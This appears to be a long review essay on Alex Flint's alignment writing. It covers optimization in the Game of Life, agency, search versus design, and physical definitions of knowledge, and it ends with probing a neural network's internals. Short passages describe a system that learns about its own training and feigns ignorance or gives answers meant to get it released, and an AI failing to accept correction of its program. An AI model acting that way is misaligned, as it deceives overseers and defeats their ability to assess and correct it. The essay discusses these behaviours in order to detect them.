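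Ngo also asked whether trees and bacteria, which started small and have radically reshaped the Earth, have AI-like perception and cognition. Flint replied that he sees no fundamental difference between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs. He does see one between them and things like rocks, armchairs and the driverless cars of the time, none of which starts small and goes on to reshape a large region. He had almost called his conjecture the "life hypothesis". Ngo objected that some of the things Flint was grouping together are intelligent and some aren't, and that such an unusual use of "AI" would cause confusion.

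Flint's reply also conflicts with his own condition about exploding stars. Bacteria have changed the whole atmosphere, but we can't adjust the first bacterium to make them arrange the Earth into whatever simple shape we choose. Humans and future AIs could plausibly meet the condition, but present-day trees and bacteria could not. The condition resembles retargetability, and Flint had already observed in 2020 that trees are hard to retarget.

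### Worlds that cannot forget

Many states of Life can lead to the same next state, so a machine can erase debris. Our physical laws, however, are reversible. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that this makes the task impossible on average unless the surroundings are special in some way, for example mostly empty.

In a reversible world of the same size, with two states per cell, any one corner pattern has 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) possible surroundings, and each must lead to a different final grid. Only about 2^(0.08 × 10⁶⁰) grids match a given smiley face in at least 99% of their cells, so the pattern would fail in almost every case, however intelligent it was. This is the entropy objection to Flint's definition of optimization on a larger scale.

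Flint agreed that reversibility matters and asked for a better test world. Cunningham suggested Critters, a reversible grid world that also supports computers, although self-copying machines there would need a supply of "food". So whether a small pattern can control a large region depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. Living things on Earth can grow and build because they have sunlight and fuel.

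### Robustness and retargetability in Life

Life is also convenient for making Flint's measures more precise, because it has exact rules and no built-in boundary between agent and environment. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (October 2021), by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, represents an agent as a finite pattern and its environment as another pattern, called a context. It combines the two by replacing part of the context with the agent's live cells and a one-cell border around them.

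A goal is a set of grid states. An agent is robust for a goal within a set of contexts if the grid eventually reaches a state in the goal when started from any context in the set. The system looks more like an optimizer if the set of contexts is larger or the goal is smaller.

Their main example is an eater, a small stable pattern that can absorb a glider and return to its original shape. The contexts are grids that are empty except for gliders travelling towards the eater, and the goal is a grid containing only the eater. The eater is robust for that goal within those contexts, much as a ball ends up at the bottom of a valley from many starting points. Disturbances are part of the starting context, so to test what happens if something hits the eater after 1,000 steps, we would start with a glider at the right distance.

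An agent is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the agent produces a pattern that is robust for that goal in the same set of contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, lets it put a glider into any quarter of the grid. This works in contexts whose fixed debris stays clear of the gun and the four paths its gliders could take. Rotation changes many cells but is simple to describe, so it is a small change only by some measures. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of changes, contexts and goals, so their definitions don't yet give a score.

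They also suspect that robustness and retargetability may conflict. A computer built in Life is easy to retarget by changing its input, but for the same reason, debris that alters the input can make it pursue the wrong goal.

In these terms, the control question is whether there is a corner pattern that is robust for the smiley face within nearly all random contexts. Krakovna and Kumar ask whether there might be a theorem that, for some class of contexts, a pattern has to do something like perception to be robust. Such a theorem would prove a version of the AI hypothesis. The choice of contexts would matter a great deal, because the eater needs no perception to deal with gliders that all arrive along the right line.

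### Is there a fact about what is an agent?

*Pitfalls of the agent model*, which Flint wrote about two weeks before the Life essay, lists twelve mistakes that can come from assuming that an agent has a fixed decision rule. Designers who assume this may think that people must hand over influence to an AI at a single moment, and so must first solve a wide range of philosophical and technical problems. An AI that assumes this about people may infer a child's values and expect them to stay the same in adulthood. An AI that assumes this about itself may be unable to understand why anyone would try to correct its program.

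Some of the twelve don't really follow from the model. Flint says seeing others as having fixed decision rules encourages fighting rather than negotiating, but a fixed rule can still take account of an offer. It can also learn, if its output depends on everything the agent has observed. His argument is stronger where the physical machinery changes. In Life, the memory that holds a program is made of the same cells as everything else, so a stray glider can rewrite it.

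Flint concluded that we should look for a "post-agent model" of things that influence the future. The control question is a step toward such a model, since one can state it without mentioning observations, actions or decision rules.

He later went further in a review of a post about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Flint took Dennett's main lesson to be that there is "no fact of the matter" about which things are truly agents, and he finds this most powerful when we apply it to ourselves. But he worried about what anyone should do in practice about the danger from powerful AI if agency depends on the observer.

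In the Life essay, Flint calls the possibility of AI a basic property of physics and compares it to the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. This can be true even if there is no fact about what counts as an agent, as long as we define AI by its influence. Once we have decided how closely the grid must resemble a smiley face, either some corner pattern succeeds in 99% of cases or none does, whatever we call it. The Life essay itself treats words like "agents" and "optimizers" as ways of understanding such patterns. Defining AI by its influence also partly answers Flint's worry, because people can study and try to prevent a harmful physical effect without agreeing on whether its cause is an agent.

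The AI hypothesis is harder to reconcile with his later view. One observer might describe an ash-clearing routine as a simple mechanism, and another might say it perceives the ash and decides what to do. Unless someone can define perception and cognition in physical terms, there may be no fact about which observer is right, and so no fact about whether the routine is a counterexample.

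## Can we tell what a machine knows from its physical structure?

### Search and design

An observer would have to understand how a machine works inside to decide whether it perceives or thinks. Flint had already considered what makes such understanding possible in *Search versus design* (August 2020), which contrasts two ways of engineering. In search, someone specifies an objective, and a program tests many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. In design, people build from parts they understand.

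Design alternates between construction, which joins pieces together until something works, and factorization, which reorganises the result into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. For example, a programmer might write a tangle of code that minimises a function, then wrap it with a note on what to put in and what comes out, so that the details can be forgotten. Flint calls a part together with its description an abstraction layer. Search constructs but never factorizes, because trial and error works just as well on a tangle. Most possible programs are tangles, so search usually produces one.

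A neural network trained to sort lists of whole numbers could pass every test and still fail on longer lists or larger numbers than the tests included. Flint wouldn't trust such a network with people's lives without working out what each part of it does. He therefore proposes automating design so that computers produce things along with descriptions of them, but he admits that nobody knows how to do this.

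Readers objected that search can also produce recognisable parts, since evolution gave animals bones and stomachs. Flint replied that parts aren't enough without accurate descriptions of what they do. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a tool for inspecting finished networks can also serve as a training objective, so that search favours networks the tool can interpret. This is a good objection, but the result depends on the tool. Flint's essay describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks so that a simple flowchart would predict their outputs. On one task, the flowchart's predictions matched the network's outputs 85–90% of the time, but nothing in the training required the network to work like a flowchart internally.

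By 2026, AI systems write a great deal of software, so computers now do part of what Flint called design. The networks that write it are still products of search. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, says in its essay *intentional design* that the outcome of training is a mystery at all but the coarsest level.

### Why look for a physical definition?

We might be able to find out what a network has learned even without understanding the whole network. Flint took up this problem in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a sequence of six essays. He would be mildly concerned if his robot vacuum had stored pictures of people, but much more concerned if it had built a sophisticated model of human psychology.

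He also worried about systems that learn about their own training. Such a system could give whatever answers would persuade its makers to release it. Asking it what it knows wouldn't help, and neither would offering it bets, because it might accept losses now to look ignorant.

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint asks what it means physically for knowledge to accumulate in a region of space. He imagines a sealed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers, and someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in one part of it. A good definition would let us test this claim without assuming that the region contains an agent or a computer. It should also cover everything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future. Flint doesn't require a practical method of detection, so a definition could succeed even if applying it took an impossible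 number of measurements.

He hoped such a definition might also separate agents from other optimizing systems, because a building crew accumulates knowledge as it works, while a ball rolling into a valley does not. He tried four definitions in May and June 2021 and rejected all of them.

### Resemblance

A sailing ship's crew surveys a coast and draws a map of it. The map looks more and more like the coast, so we might say that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region increasingly resembles its surroundings. We could check this by comparing the brightness of points on the map with the brightness of the ground they represent.

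The definition fails if the crew keeps the map in a computer. The computer's memory still depends on the shape of the coast, but its pattern of electric charges looks nothing like a coastline. Flint concludes that no measure of resemblance based on a single snapshot will work, because a map can take too many forms. But with many snapshots, we can ask whether the memory would have been different if the coast had been different.

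### Mutual information

Mutual information measures this kind of dependence. It is the number of bits by which knowing the state of one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If H is the entropy of something (the uncertainty about its state, in bits), the mutual information between A and B is

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A and B together).

Suppose a computer with a camera searches the shipping container for an object that is equally likely to be in any of eight places. Finding the right place takes three yes-or-no questions, so the object's position has an entropy of 3 bits. Before the search, the computer's memory is always blank, and the mutual information between the position and the memory is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 bits. After the search, the memory holds one of eight values, each matching a different place, and the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. We would have to repeat the experiment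 many times to measure this, but we wouldn't need to know how the computer stores the position.

Flint's counterexample is the computer's case. Light bounces off the object and hits the case as well as the camera. The light may excite electrons or break chemical bonds in the case, and the pattern of these changes depends on where the object is. If a complete microscopic description of the case would reveal the object's position, the case also has 3 bits of mutual information with that position. By this definition, the case knows as much about the object's position as the computer does.

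The definition also fails for self-knowledge. A computer that uses a microscope to map its own circuits is learning something. But everything, even a rock, has the maximum possible mutual information with itself from the start, so the definition can't count this as a gain in knowledge.

One reader replied that unknown noise could hide the imprint on the case. Suppose the light leaves a three-digit binary code for the object's position, but an unrelated process flips each digit with 50% probability. The case then has zero mutual information with the position, because every code is equally likely wherever the object is.

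This works only if the noise is almost total. Suppose the object can be in just two places, and each trace on the case points to the right one 51% of the time. A single trace provides only about 0.0003 bits. But with 100,000 traces whose errors are independent, about 51,000 will point to the right place, and the chance that most point to the wrong one is about one in ten billion. Ordinary light leaves a vast number of traces, so moderate noise wouldn't save the definition unless it affected many of them in the same way.

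Another reader thought we should accept the simple definition and build on it. On this view, the case does know, in a very basic sense, where the object is. We can then define know-how as the ability to take part successfully in some pattern, as a screw does when it fits a threaded hole. Information is accessible, relative to a goal, if it improves something's ability to achieve that goal. The traces on the case don't improve its ability to achieve anything, so the case can't use the information in them. Flint liked the emphasis on usefulness but asked how to define a goal. That is a serious difficulty, because we can't use a definition of knowledge that depends on goals to find out whether something has goals.

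### Digital abstraction layers

The computer's record of the object is much easier to read than the traces on its case, because we only need to know whether each memory cell is on or off, not the exact arrangement of its electrons. Flint tried to use this difference by defining a digital abstraction layer, which is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states into high-level states such that the current high-level state is enough to predict the next one.

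The bits in a computer's memory form such a layer. So do the four letters of DNA, each of which covers many slightly different arrangements of atoms. Enthusiasts have built a pattern in the Game of Life that runs a larger Game of Life, in which each large cell is made up of thousands of small ones. The states of the large cells form a digital abstraction layer because they follow Life's rules. Recording whether each row has an even or odd number of small "on" cells does not form such a layer, because those facts aren't enough to predict what comes next.

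Digital abstraction layers differ from the abstraction layers in *Search versus design*, which need a description that people find simple and useful. A digital abstraction layer needs only predictable high-level states. A trained network running on a computer has one, since its stored numbers determine the next step of its calculation, but it may have very few layers of the kind described in *Search versus design*.

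Flint's new definition counts only mutual information between the high-level states of a region and the detailed state of the whole system. He says this excludes the traces on the computer's case, but it may not. If light breaks a chemical bond and the bond stays broken, "intact" and "broken" are two high-level states, and the current state predicts the next. To exclude such traces, the definition would have to require high-level states to do more than persist.

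Flint's counterexample is a computer that records everything its camera sees. Suppose each picture shows which of eight places the object is in (3 bits) and which of four lamps is on (2 bits). The recording has 5 bits of mutual information with the container. A program that works out the object's position and then deletes the picture leaves only 3 bits. By this definition, the program has reduced the computer's knowledge, even if the position was all anyone wanted to know.

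No calculation on stored data can increase its mutual information with the outside world, so by this measure, turning raw recordings into a model of human psychology would never count as gaining knowledge. Yet this is what Flint wanted to detect in his vacuum.

A reader suggested that knowledge is ready for use when its representation is simple enough. Flint answered with the example of a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's position every night. The carvings are simpler than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, but the textbook is far more useful.

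### Effects on action

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint turned from what a system stores to what it does. One of his examples is a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it gathers signals, it settles on one position, and just before it transmits, it will succeed only if the satellite is there. Flint suggests that accumulating knowledge may mean becoming more sensitive to how the world is. This makes a system less robust in one respect, because it would do worse if the world suddenly turned out to be different.

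Flint's test is to let a system spend time in one environment, then "kidnap" it into another and compare its performance with what it would have been if it had started there. The average loss in performance over many similar environments measures how much knowledge the system had accumulated about the original one.

Flint applies the test to three go-karts approaching a right turn. The first uses a camera to plan ahead. The second drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its direction and carries on. The third drives like the second but records all its sensor data. At the last moment, we freeze the world and replace the right turn with a left turn. Flint gives no lap times, so the figures below are invented.

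| Go-kart | Left turn from the start | Left turn swapped in | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 40 seconds | 44 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Bumps into walls | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Bumps into walls and records | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 0 seconds |

The planning kart is still the fastest after the swap, but it is the only kart that loses time, because it had prepared for a right turn. The recording kart loses none, so the test works in the case where the previous definition failed.

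The test can also indicate knowledge where there is none. Suppose a kart drives through deep water and floods its engine. If we then move it to a dry track, it will do worse than if it had started there. By Flint's definition, the kart has accumulated knowledge of the wet track, but it has only been damaged. The test also requires us to pick out an agent we can move and a measure of its performance, although Flint had hoped to avoid assuming an agent at all.

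In Flint's own counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so by this definition the crew accumulated no knowledge. One reader wasn't troubled by this, since people often acquire information and then die. Flint replied that we can't say the knowledge was lost with the ship if under the definition it never existed. The case matters for safety because Flint would want to know about the vacuum's model of psychology before the vacuum acted on it.

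Charlie Steiner thought we call the map knowledge because we expect someone to be able to read it. A definition that captures this would need to model the possible readers around the map. Someone else suggested doing this with basins of attraction. Under this proposal, a map contains knowledge for a helmsman if giving it to him, and changing little else, would let the ship reach its port from a wider range of starting conditions. This covers a map that nobody uses, but it works only for a helmsman who wants to go somewhere the map shows.

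John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered a model from economics in which a lack of information constrains choice. He imagines a medieval smith who would like to treat iron differently depending on its composition, but who must treat two kinds the same way if he can't tell them apart. Suppose the right treatment yields 10 ploughs and the wrong one yields 4, and the two kinds are equally common. Either treatment then yields 7 ploughs on average. A label identifying the iron removes the constraint and raises the average to 10.

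In this model, the label increases the smith's options whether or not the smith ever uses it, so the lost map can count as knowledge too. But the model doesn't solve the problem of the recorder. Raw recordings of a coast distinguish at least as many possible coasts as a map drawn from them, so they allow at least as many choices. The map is better only because people have limited time and ability to work things out, so Wentworth's model would need to include those limits.

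### The philosophical literature

Flint closed the sequence with a short review of earlier theories. Probability theory describes how to update beliefs on evidence, which helps someone building a machine that learns. It helps much less with recognising knowledge inside a machine that a search process has already produced. Flint compares it to an assembly manual for one desktop computer, which would be a poor definition of computation.

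Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier cases are well-known counterexamples in which a justified belief is true only by luck. For example, a traveller sees a mirage and believes there is water there. By chance, there is water under a rock at the same spot. The belief is justified and true, but most people would say the traveller doesn't know there is water there.

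Philosophers have tried adding a fourth condition, for example that the belief must come from a reliable process or that the fact must have caused it. In 1994, Linda Zagzebski gave a general method for constructing counterexamples to such proposals. She starts with a justified but false belief that meets the new condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, Flint's main source, reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance.

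Flint found this literature "extremely disappointing". He thought it paid too much attention to the meaning of words like "know" and took for granted that there are subjects with beliefs. His criticism is fair for his purpose, since he needed to identify knowledge without first identifying a believer. But he admits he had only a limited view of the field, and some of its ideas, such as reliability and causation, are closer to his than he suggests, because they are relations that can be studied in a physical system.

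The philosophical theory of teleosemantics fits Flint's examples better than any of his four definitions. It holds that a thing represents whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. Surveyors correct a map until it fits the coast, so it represents the coast even if it is lost at sea before anyone uses it. Nothing adjusts the traces on a computer's case to fit an object's position, so they don't represent that position. However, the theory makes representation depend on history. If a surveyor's map and an accidental pattern of stains were physically identical, only the map would represent the coast, and we could not tell which was which by inspecting the paper.

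### Reading a network's internals

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) applied philosophical definitions of knowledge to large language models and found gaps and inconsistencies in how researchers use the word. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether language models can really know things. Their work addresses what it means for a model to know a fact. Flint's concern also requires finding that knowledge without relying on the model's answers.

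A common method is to use a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. Suppose we want to know whether a robot vacuum's network keeps track of whether its owner is asleep. We could record its internal numbers on many occasions, with the owner asleep on half of them, and find a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the two groups. If this probe was right 90% of the time on new occasions, the network's internal state would have at least 0.53 bits of mutual information with whether the owner was asleep, out of a possible 1 bit.

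A probe meets Flint's requirement of not trusting the system's answers, but not his requirement of assuming nothing about the region, because we need to know in advance that the region contains a computer and which numbers to read. This hardly matters to engineers inspecting a network they trained themselves.

A bigger problem is that the probe may work out the answer itself, and we would wrongly credit the network. Flint later raised this problem using the example of a video camera that only records pictures. An outside program that can judge sleepiness from pictures could make the camera seem to be keeping track of sleepiness. Limiting the probe to a weighted sum makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the owner usually sleeps in the dark, the probe might detect only that the lights are off, so we would also have to test it with the owner asleep in a bright room.

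We can learn more by changing the network's internal numbers so that the probe reads "awake" while the owner is asleep. If the vacuum then starts cleaning noisily beside the bed, the network was probably using those numbers to guide its behaviour. This is similar to Flint's kidnapping test, since the vacuum's internal state now fits a different situation from the one it is in. The raw pictures on a recorder's disk would fail this test, because changing them would not change what the recorder does.

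Changing a network's internal numbers and looking for an effect could also miss knowledge that the network isn't using yet, like the map on the sinking ship. If a system had learned about its own training but had no reason to act on this yet, a probe might find the knowledge in those numbers even though changing them had no visible effect. Engineers therefore couldn't conclude from the lack of effect that the knowledge was harmless.
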